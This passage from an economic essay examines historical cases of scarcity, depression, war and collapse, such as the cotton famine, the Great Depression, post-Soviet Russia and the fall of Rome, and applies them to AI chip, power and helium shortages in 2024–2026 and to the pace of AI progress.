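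Redirection also takes time when inventors cannot easily change fields. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, estimated that clean energy patents would rise by about a third if natural gas prices rose enough to reflect the social cost of carbon, but they also found that very few inventors patented both clean and fossil-fuel energy technologies. A specialist in gas turbines may be of little use in designing solar cells, so a shortage can reduce work in one field faster than it increases work in another.

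### Whether output recovers

Invention did not save the British cotton industry from the shortage. Output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Production and imports both recovered almost immediately after the war.

The new machines made Indian cotton more useful. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22 per cent of it in 1862 but only 15.5 to 17.9 per cent by 1866–68, so each pound yielded 5 to 8 per cent more yarn. Indian cotton was still worse than other cotton, of which mills wasted only about 10 per cent.

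Prices suggest a larger benefit than the waste figures do. Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton at the start of the war, as expected when mills had little choice but to use more of it. Its relative price began to recover in October 1862 and was back at the pre-war level by 1863, even though Indian cotton was far more plentiful relative to American cotton than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which were too minor to attract much invention, showed no such recovery. Hanlon cannot rule out that manufacturers simply learned by making more machines for Indian cotton. In either case, the machines made Indian cotton more valuable but did not make up for the lost American supply.

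A more recent case gives more support to the idea that scarcity spurs invention. In 2010 China, which produced nearly all the world's rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), sharply cut its export quotas for them. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger and colleagues found that, outside China, patents on using rare earths more effectively then increased, as did exports from industries that relied on the metals. They also estimated that rare earths are complements to other inputs, in which case theory predicts that inventors will try to get more out of the scarce material.

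That comes closest to supporting the claim that scarcity can leave an industry better off, but the shortage was mild compared with the cotton blockade. Prices fell back after 2011, mines outside China expanded, and China abolished the quotas in 2015. Rare earths also make up a small part of the cost of most products that use them, so manufacturers could keep operating and pay for research while they looked for alternatives.

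Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry (2023) found that American crop research shifted towards crops exposed to damaging heat, and estimated that this shift had offset about 20 per cent of the potential loss in farmland value since 1960. Studies of ageing have produced conflicting results. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) found that countries with faster ageing had not grown more slowly, and suggested that automation was one reason. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell compared American states and found that each 10 per cent increase in the share of people aged 60 or over reduced output per person by 5.5 per cent.

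### Tin and iron, timber and coal

In some older accounts, scarcity produced whole new technological eras. In one, a shortage of tin started the Iron Age. Bronze is mostly copper with about a tenth tin, which smiths in the eastern Mediterranean had to import over long distances, while iron ore is common almost everywhere. According to this account, when Late Bronze Age trade networks broke down around 1200 BCE, smiths had to learn to use local iron. This would explain why they adopted iron even though it was often no better than bronze at first, since plain wrought iron is fairly soft. The archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass added evidence from Greece, where bronze objects became rare in graves of the eleventh and tenth centuries BCE.

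The archaeological record does not fit this account well. Naama Yahalom-Mack and Adi Eliyahu-Behar (2015) surveyed metalworking in the southern Levant and found that bronze production continued after 1200 BCE, while systematic iron production began only in the tenth or ninth century. If a lack of tin had forced the change, iron should have taken over when trade was at its worst, not two centuries later. Ian Morris argued in 1989 that the Greek graves reflect what people chose to bury rather than how much bronze they had. Smiths had also worked iron in small amounts for centuries before 1200 BCE, so a local tin shortage may have encouraged some of them to use more iron, but it did not lead to the invention of ironworking.

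The evidence that shortages led to invention is stronger for timber and coal. In 1932 the historian John Nef argued that England used up its forests in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and had to turn to coal. London grew from roughly 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700, and firewood there became much more expensive than coal for the same amount of heat. Households switched to coal, apparently because firewood was scarce, and this required new grates and chimneys to carry away the smoke.

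Ironmaking fits Nef's account less well. George Hammersley showed in 1973 that charcoal makers mostly cut managed woodland, which grew back, so the industry was not destroying its own fuel supply. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in 1709, yet most ironmasters kept using charcoal for another four decades. Charles Hyde argues that they did so because coke iron was more expensive to make until the 1750s. They would have been less able to keep using charcoal during a general timber famine.

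Other places ran short of wood without turning to coal. Japan overcut its forests in the seventeenth century and, as Conrad Totman describes, responded by restricting logging and later planting trees extensively. Britain's cheap coal close to water was more unusual than its shortage of timber. The abundance of coal also encouraged invention. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned so much fuel that it was practical mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Because mine owners could afford to run the engine, later engineers were able to improve it.

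### When the scarce input is also the research tool

Economists have not settled which way a chip shortage would direct AI research. If compute and research labour are complements, theory predicts more work on using each chip efficiently. If they are good substitutes, it predicts more work on making researchers, human or artificial, more productive. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, support different predictions. The estimate of 2.58 implies that they are good substitutes, while the estimate of roughly 0 implies that they are complements.

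Acemoglu's condition for labour can also be applied to compute. Let x be effective compute, the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them. The table gives an illustrative calculation of how halving the number of chips changes the benefit of making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient.

| How the value of AI depends on x | Payoff to the better algorithm |
|---|---|
| √x (keeps rising fairly quickly) | Falls by 29 per cent |
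| ln x (each doubling adds the same value) | Does not change |
| 1 − 1/x (approaches a ceiling) | Doubles |

Cunningham and colleagues find that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If every point of capability were worth the same, the middle row would therefore apply, and a shortage would leave the incentive unchanged. If later points are worth more money, as they might be if they allow AI to do whole jobs, a shortage would weaken the incentive. A shortage would strengthen the incentive only if a laboratory gained little from further progress, for example because its products were already good enough for its customers.

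The historical cases are also unusually favourable to invention, because the inventors needed little of what was scarce. An engineer in Lancashire did not need American cotton to design a gin for Indian cotton. Solar researchers in the 1970s used little oil, and robot makers employ engineers more than the middle-aged factory workers whom robots replace. AI researchers, by contrast, need the scarce chips for their experiments.

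In the late 1990s, agreements between the US National Institutes of Health and DuPont made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016) found that research building on those mice then increased, attracted new scientists and explored more varied questions. Scarcer compute could have the reverse effect, with AI laboratories running only the experiments they expect to succeed. They could protect their research by using chips that now serve customers, but they would then lose revenue that pays for it.

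Even if AI researchers responded to a compute shortage as strongly as inventors responded to energy prices, they might not make up for the lost compute. At Popp's rate, doubling the price would eventually increase patents by about 27 per cent. These patents reflect effort to save the scarce input, not research productivity, which would have to rise by 41 per cent in the basic equation to offset a halving of compute. The decline in solar patents while energy prices were still rising also suggests that the response may be short-lived. Researchers short of chips might quickly adopt efficient methods they had neglected, then find further gains harder. Software changes faster than power stations or cotton gins, so both the early gains and the slowdown could come sooner.

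A shortage of workers is more likely to bring an intelligence explosion forward than a shortage of chips, because it raises the value of automation, including AI, without reducing the compute available to develop AI. Faster population ageing might therefore direct more money and talent into AI, as it has into industrial robots. This would do little to speed up an intelligence explosion if the new systems only operated warehouses, or if the missing workers were the engineers who build chip factories and power lines.

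## Historical studies of depressions, wars and collapses

A depression, war or collapse can damage the banks, universities and governments that help inventors find a way round a shortage, whereas a cotton blockade or a rise in oil prices leaves them working. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil says that the amount of computation a dollar buys rose a trillion-fold over a century, with no visible effect from the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War. The venture investor Steve Jurvetson repeats the claim in *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) and concludes that the pace of innovation does not depend on the economy. If they are right, the hardware for an intelligence explosion would arrive roughly on schedule despite almost any crisis.

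### What the computing curve rests on

Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on 49 well-known calculators and computers. According to *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. Doubling every three years means growth of 26 per cent a year, or about 10,000-fold over the forty years to 1950. But a forty-year average can hide large changes in the growth rate. Machines would have reached the same level by 1950 if they had improved by 3 per cent a year until 1940 and 2.3-fold a year after that.

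*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which covers the prices and speeds of 253 devices, found a pattern closer to an abrupt break than to a smooth curve. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper, and computing productivity grew by around 3 per cent a year, much like productivity in the rest of the economy. The typical machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as powerful as the typical machine of 1900–1939. Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimates in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998) that calculators had already improved a thousandfold on manual methods by 1940, but he also thinks progress sped up when electronic computers appeared during the war.

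The early data are also poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the figures for only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three, which equals 37 years of progress at 3 per cent a year. Errors that large could easily hide a depression that set calculators back by a decade. The chart is therefore weak evidence that the Depression did no harm. For the Second World War, the better data suggest that computing sped up.

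A chart of leading machines also doesn't show local disasters. In Berlin in 1941, the engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a programmable computer made of telephone relays. An air raid destroyed it in 1943, and Zuse spent the last months of the war moving its successor to Bavaria. The chart shows no dip because engineers in Britain and the United States kept building faster machines.

Kurzweil explains the smooth curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He treats recessions and the Great Depression as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. This fits American output after the 1930s quite well, but not after 2008, when output never returned to its earlier path.

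More importantly, the leading economies kept functioning through every crisis on the chart. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but IBM had enough cash to keep making tabulating machines that few customers wanted, and it opened a new research laboratory in 1933. Two years later the Social Security Act required the government to keep records on some 26 million workers, and IBM had the machines ready. The chart shows at most that computing gets through crises in which some firms still have money and some government is still buying machines.

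### Productivity and patents in the Great Depression

Some economists go further than Kurzweil and think that technology advanced unusually fast during the Depression. The economic historian Alexander Field (2003) argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that the United States made more technological progress between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of its history. He measures progress by growth in multifactor productivity, which is the growth in output not explained by growth in labour and capital. The table gives his figures in per cent a year.

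| Period | Private economy | Railways | Electric utilities | Telephones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 2.51 | 1.60 |
| 1929–41 | 2.27 | 2.91 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| 1941–48 | 1.51 | 2.56 | 5.87 | 0.53 |

The result depends on the choice of end year. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, had compared 1929 with 1937 and found slower growth than in the 1920s. But 14.3 per cent of workers were unemployed in 1937, and productivity usually looks worse when factories run well below capacity. Field chose 1941 because unemployment had fallen to 9.9 per cent, while only 2.5 per cent of the country's 1941–45 military spending had taken place. Economists still dispute the ranking. Robert Gordon pointed out that firms kept old buildings and machines in use for longer during the Depression, so the usual data understate their capital and overstate their productivity. With his adjustments, productivity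 grew slightly faster in 1950–64 than in 1928–50. Field replies that Gordon's capital adjustment ignores the fact that worn-out machines do less work.

Even on Field's figures, the acceleration was modest. Growth of 2.27 per cent a year raises productivity by 31 per cent in 12 years. At the rate of the 1920s, productivity would have risen by 26 per cent in that time and taken about 14 years to rise by 31 per cent.

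The railways are the closest example of scarcity driving invention. Their capital stock shrank after 1931, and they raised productivity mainly by reorganising their operations. But much of the other progress Field describes came from higher spending. Manufacturers employed 10,918 people in research and development in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, slightly more than in the 1920s. Governments kept building roads, which made lorries and suburban housing more productive. Firms were also still applying ideas from the 1920s. Industrial researchers had more resources than before even though the country was poor, whereas a chip shortage would leave AI researchers with fewer.

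National figures also cannot show what would have happened without the Depression. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, come closer by using a century of patents to compare parts of the country where bank failures were much more common with parts where they were less so. In the areas hit hardest, patenting by independent inventors, who worked outside companies, fell sharply and stayed low, mostly because the inventors had lost access to finance. The decline was largest among young and inexperienced inventors and for lower-quality patents. Babina and colleagues also report that innovation by large firms rose.

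The loss may have been smaller than the number of patents suggests. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, found no observable change in how often later patents cited inventions from these areas. Some inventors took jobs in firms, where they eventually produced more influential patents, and there was no immediate exodus from the affected areas. But the estimate measures only the difference between areas. If the Depression also reduced invention where the banks survived, the estimate would not include that part of the loss.

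Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that bank failures reduced both the amount and the quality of innovation by firms, especially those doing research in capital-intensive industries. Innovation held up nationally because enough research firms were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital. This is consistent with Field's national figures and suggests that the strong record of the 1930s was partly luck.

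An AI laboratory that depends on outside investors and expensive chips is much like the firms that suffered most in the 1930s. If a financial crash followed the same pattern, researchers would move from such laboratories to companies that can fund research from their profits. AI progress might then slow less than one would expect from the number of failed start-ups, provided the profitable companies kept buying chips.

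### War research and war production

The American government responded to the Second World War partly by paying for research. Its Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with universities and companies, at a cost of over half a billion dollars, for work that included radar, the proximity fuse and the mass production of penicillin. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, identified the inventions that OSRD paid for and compared later growth in patenting across combinations of county and technology, such as electronics in the Boston area. Where OSRD had funded more research, patenting rose sharply and stayed higher until at least the 1970s. High-tech employment and the founding of new companies also rose. These effects outlasted the funding, apparently because inventors and firms benefited from being near one another.

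Local clusters can grow partly by attracting people from elsewhere, so these results do not show how much the war increased invention in the country as a whole. Gross and Sampat have stronger evidence that invention shifted permanently towards the technologies OSRD had funded.

Mass production improved unevenly during the war. The number of hours needed to build one type of cargo ship fell by half in ten months, but output per hour in the munitions industries as a whole rose by only about 25 per cent between 1939 and 1944. In other industries it fell in 1942 and 1943. Civilian firms lost skilled workers, managers and new equipment to the war. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, argues that learning to mass-produce ships and aircraft was of little use later, because peacetime industry never again made that mix of goods. Manufacturing productivity was lower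 in 1948 than in 1941. In later work, Field attributes this partly to the sudden switch to unfamiliar products and partly to shortages of materials that left people and machines idle.

The Second World War advanced technology where the government paid for research and probably held it back in much of ordinary industry. Computing was one of the fields that benefited. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer built at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate artillery tables, and Britain built Colossus to break German codes. The war probably led to both machines being built sooner. But it also interrupted the work of John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry, who had nearly finished a smaller electronic computer in Iowa when they left for war work in 1942 and never returned to it. We can't know how far inventors would have got in the 1940s without the war.

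During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers still had their laboratories but lost access to one another's work, and money could not prevent that loss. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) found that scientists whose fields had relied on recent research from the other side published less in top journals afterwards than those who had relied on research from home. They also introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

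### Russian science after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, its scientists lost much of their funding in peacetime. Russian spending on research and development fell by roughly three-quarters in real terms between 1990 and 1995. Russia had about a million researchers in 1990 and little more than 400,000 ten years later. Most of those who left research took other jobs in Russia rather than emigrating.

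Ina Ganguli (2017) measured how emergency grants affected scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists from the former Soviet Union, many of whom then earned only a few tens of dollars a month. To qualify, a scientist needed a minimum number of recent articles in leading journals. Scientists just above and just below this cut-off should be very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Ganguli found that the grant more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science, with effects that lasted well beyond the first year.

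The individual grants cost about $14 million in total, a small sum for an effect of that size. They had such a large effect because institutes, colleagues and equipment were still in place, and what researchers lacked was a living wage. A few hundred dollars would keep a mathematician at work, but it would not keep a chip factory running. The result applies to people who had already published well, so it does not show whether small grants could have trained a new generation.

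Some of the knowledge survived because more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians in the fields where the Soviets were strong then published less, probably because the newcomers competed with them for a limited number of jobs and journal pages. A healthy country can therefore take in experts from a failing one without gaining as much research as the failing country loses.

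### The loss of writing and Roman crafts

Around 1200 BCE, fires and attacks destroyed the palaces of Mycenaean Greece within a few decades. Their clerks had kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. Nearly all the surviving texts are lists of things such as sheep, rations and bronze, and specialists have recognised the handwriting of only a few dozen clerks at Pylos, one of the major palaces. When the palaces fell, nobody needed the accounts or trained new clerks, and Greece was without writing for about four centuries.

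Writing survived on Cyprus, where towns kept trading and people went on using a script related to Linear B. The Phoenician cities in what is now Lebanon also came through the crisis, and Greeks adapted their alphabet in about the eighth century BCE. The alphabet was better for most purposes because it had only about two dozen letters, while Linear B had nearly 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods. Greek speakers on Cyprus kept their older script for centuries longer, so the loss of Linear B may have made it easier for mainland Greeks to adopt the alphabet. But the mainland Greeks were illiterate for four centuries first, and they could not have borrowed an alphabet if their neighbours had collapsed as completely as they had.

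The archaeologist and historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes a similar loss in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). Under the empire, even peasants in many provinces owned well-made pottery, used coins and lived or worked under tiled roofs. After the western empire broke up, these things became rare or disappeared. Britain fared worst. Potters there stopped using the wheel within decades of the end of Roman rule, and it did not return for about three hundred years. Ward-Perkins argues that in some respects Britain became poorer than it had been before the Romans arrived.

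He argues that the Roman economy collapsed so severely because it was so specialised. Families had stopped making their own pots because they could buy better ones from large workshops, often far away. When the roads, the currency and the army's orders disappeared, so did the workshops, and few people nearby still knew how to make the goods themselves. The most advanced goods were the most vulnerable because they depended on the largest number of distant specialists and customers. Today's advanced chips are an extreme example.

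Joseph McConnell and colleagues (2018) checked the size of the Roman decline by measuring lead in a Greenland ice core covering 1100 BCE to 800 CE, with samples fine enough to follow changes from year to year. Roman smelters released lead when they extracted silver from ore, and the wind carried some of it north. Emissions peaked in the first two centuries CE, fell sharply during the Antonine Plague, which began in 165, and stayed low for more than five hundred years. The turning point in the lead record therefore came three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne in 476. However, the record mostly reflects silver mining and production, so exhausted Spanish mines could explain part of the fall.

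Pots and lead don't measure invention directly, and some technology spread while ordinary goods were getting worse. Monks at Nendrum, in the north of Ireland, built a tide mill in about 619, and watermills became common in much of early medieval Europe. The eastern half of the Roman Empire remained rich until around 600 and preserved much of the learning that the West had lost. The archaeology does show that people can lose a useful craft, even one as old as the potter's wheel, and go without it for ten generations.

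### Scheidel's case for the fall of Rome

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that modern economic growth began in Europe because Rome fell and no empire ever replaced it there. He thinks Rome's fall was necessary for the Industrial Revolution, but not enough to cause it. At its height, Rome ruled about four-fifths of all Europeans, and no later ruler came close. Europe's many states had to compete for trade, weapons and skilled people. A thinker or entrepreneur rejected by one ruler could try another, as Columbus did before he found a sponsor. China, by contrast, kept reuniting under a single government, which could stop a line of development across the whole country.

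India was also divided for most of its history and did not industrialise first, so division cannot be the whole explanation, and Scheidel does not say it is. He supports his argument with careful but untestable counterfactuals about how easily someone could have rebuilt the Roman Empire. Medieval Europe also had a shared church and a shared language of scholarship, both inherited from Rome. If those were essential, the collapse helped because it destroyed Rome's government but spared part of its culture.

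If Scheidel is right, a collapse might raise the chance that a civilisation eventually makes great technological advances. But if an intelligence explosion would otherwise happen within decades, a collapse would not bring it forward. More than 1,200 years passed between the last western Roman emperor and Newcomen's steam engine, and Western Europe spent several of those centuries recovering.

### What the survivors kept

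The size of the loss does not explain these differences well. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, far more than the Depression or the end of the Soviet Union did, but it caused no general loss of skills such as writing or pottery. Governments, universities, guilds and trade routes survived, and the remaining workers earned more. The historian David Herlihy argued that expensive labour then encouraged labour-saving inventions, including the printing press. This is hard to prove, because Gutenberg's press came a century after the plague.

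A surviving institution helps mainly by keeping skilled people together and paid. Waldinger (2016) separated the effect of losing scientists from that of losing buildings and equipment by studying German universities, which lost both. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from 1933, and Allied bombing later destroyed laboratories and lecture halls. Bombed departments produced less research for a time but recovered after the war, while departments that had lost scientists were still less productive decades later. Losing people therefore did more lasting damage than losing property, at least in a country that rebuilt with outside help.

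Trade supplied both goods and ideas. Greek towns could relearn writing from the Phoenicians, and post-war Germany could buy equipment from the United States. Trade also lets an undamaged region shorten a crisis elsewhere, as long as someone can still reach that region. In each case where invention sped up, someone was also willing to pay for it, whether a company with reserves or a government at war. Russia in the 1990s had hardship but no such buyer, and invention did not speed up there.

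These patterns come from very few cases, and the cases are not independent. The two strongest examples of rapid invention, the 1930s and the Second World War, both come from the United States in consecutive decades. Americans who worked in the new laboratories of the 1930s went on to run wartime projects, so the war might have produced less if the Depression had stopped industrial research. Historians also chose many of these cases because something remarkable followed. Lists of inventions from these periods include nylon, radar and ENIAC, but they cannot include the machines that young inventors would have built if their banks had not failed.

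A similar bias affects studies of whole societies. Mycenaean clerks left tablets and Rome left ruins and a written history, but a small society that lost its technology and then disappeared may have left no known trace. People writing today also live in a world where industry eventually followed the fall of Rome, which makes the collapse look more like a step towards industry than it would have in 700. Both effects make crises seem less harmful to invention than they were.

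The most reassuring cases also come from a time when one undamaged region could make almost everything it needed. During the Second World War, an American university could build the world's fastest computer from radio valves made in American factories. The most advanced AI chips now depend on factories in Taiwan, lithography machines from the Netherlands, and materials from Japan, so a crisis could stop chip production even if it left one of these places undamaged.

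## How AI development has fared under shortages of chips and power

In the shortages of chips and electricity between 2024 and 2026, supply grew quickly but demand grew faster, whereas in the cotton famine and the oil crises supply fell. A laboratory that wanted to triple its computing power but could only double it was short of chips, even though it had more than ever before. These years are therefore good evidence about what happens when growth falls short of plans, but much weaker evidence about what happens when supply falls. Two episodes come closer to a real loss: a war that cut off almost a third of the world's helium, and American controls on the chips that Chinese companies may buy.

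### Electricity

Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world electricity demand rose by 3 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by data centres built for AI rose by 50 per cent, according to Enlit's report on the same study. In April 2025, the agency had projected that data centres' electricity use would grow by 15 per cent a year, from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. Use in 2025 was slightly above that path, despite complaints about the grid.

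The same IEA study finds that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, but additional use has more than offset the savings. If AI data centres ran only such tasks, a 50 per cent rise in their electricity use in a year would mean about fifteen times as many tasks.

A region with spare power stations can still lack the transformers and power electronics to deliver electricity as densely as AI servers need it. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and projects another fourfold rise by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

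Texas has imposed the most dramatic restriction so far. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects' finances, ownership, and use of power and water. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The grid operator postponed "Batch Zero", a study to determine how much power the first group of applicants could have. The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026).

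Most of those 474 gigawatts are probably for data centres that will never be built. All the AI computing in the world draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the Texas queue alone would multiply it several times over. Developers often apply in several places and build in one. An audit that removed speculative applications could help the serious ones, although it would delay them while it lasted.

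The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause may not apply in about 50 counties outside the main grid, or to sites that generate all their own power. Several developers had already chosen to generate their own. Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas turbines to run Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, and finished the first phase in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years. But on-site generation mostly replaces the wait for a grid connection with a wait for equipment, since manufacturers of large turbines have orders for years ahead.

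### The forecast for 2030

In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. Its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and the "latency wall", a delay within training runs that adding chips cannot remove. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4 and the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The Decoder reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

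The table compares the assumed rate with Epoch's later measurements, most of them from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs (assumed in 2024) | 4-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, 2023 | about 6-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5-fold |
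| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases 4,096-fold in six years. The same increase would take seven years if compute grew as fast as the largest data centre, and nine if it grew as fast as chip sales. On these figures, 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by 2030 looks somewhat optimistic, though still possible. Epoch AI sees some signs that chip sales have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

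AI laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If a group starts with a quarter of the total and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, it would have all of it in about three years. At threefold growth, this would take seven or eight years. So a slowdown in chip production can take years to affect the companies that matter most for an intelligence explosion, and would affect cloud customers and smaller AI firms first.

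Construction times are another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build. A data centre that needs more than a gigawatt typically takes one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion, planned at over 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Investors then have to commit money long before they see what the previous generation of models can do, and some will prefer to wait.

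AI companies may also run short of cash. In June 2026 Epoch calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that still forecasts continued growth to 2030, lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

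### Chips, memory and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January 2026 its managers said the main bottleneck for AI was their own output of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. They did not think electricity was holding back their cloud customers, who had begun planning for it five or six years earlier, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October TSMC had sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and construction. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다* that demand still exceeded supply after TSMC accounted for its customers' power and finances, and that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027.

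TSMC was investing its own money on the assumption that demand was strong. In July, it raised its planned 2026 investment from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This is stronger evidence than its statements about demand, because a chip seller has an interest in describing demand as strong, especially in a week when investors were selling off chip shares.

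That money will not relieve the present shortage. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in July that developing a new manufacturing process, building the factories and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. Meanwhile, the company is converting equipment from an older process to a newer one, moving work between factories and trying to get more wafers out of each factory. Its total wafer capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 per cent a year.

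Computing power has grown so much faster because each new generation of chips does more calculations per wafer, and because chipmakers have shifted wafers from other products to AI. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue from that category rose 20 per cent from the previous quarter, while revenue from smartphone chips fell 4 per cent. Growth from this shift is limited, because even if TSMC made nothing else, the category's share of revenue could rise only by about half, from 66 to 100 per cent.

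Memory has followed the same pattern. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching a model's parameters from stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Analysts at the bank UBS wrote in April that AI had caused a worldwide memory shortage and that higher prices were weakening consumer demand, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). TSMC said in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of cheaper devices. For now, buyers of phones and laptops are bearing much of the cost of the shortage.

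Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, also remained short of capacity in July, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Shipments grew despite these shortages. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

The shortage is clearest in the use of trained models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce grows about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have been growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic has cut some users' quotas at busy times. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes developers' complaints about usage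 limits and blocked third-party tools.

Epoch predicted that the shortage would raise prices for the largest models and push companies to serve models more efficiently. Six months later, it found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power used for this had grown 2.6-fold. That fits the prediction, but faster memory in newer chips probably accounts for part of the difference. More efficient serving speeds up an intelligence explosion only if laboratories use some of the freed chips for research. With demand growing tenfold a year, they could instead use them all to serve customers.

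### The helium shock

Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and find leaks in vacuum chambers. On 28 February 2026 Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, the industrial complex in Qatar that produced about a third of the world's helium. Qatar stopped production there on 2 March, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked exports. Helium prices rose by 40 to 100 per cent, and Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned in March that the shortage would affect chip factories within weeks.

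Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Chipmakers have no affordable substitute for helium. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports one physicist's estimate that neon, another unreactive gas, might cost 10,000 times as much.

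The helium shortage hurt some suppliers. At a trade fair in Shanghai in March, the China sales head of VAT, a Swiss maker of components for the chip industry, said it was already affecting production at his company and others. Another executive described delays to raw materials from Israel, according to Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. One of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, rationed its deliveries.

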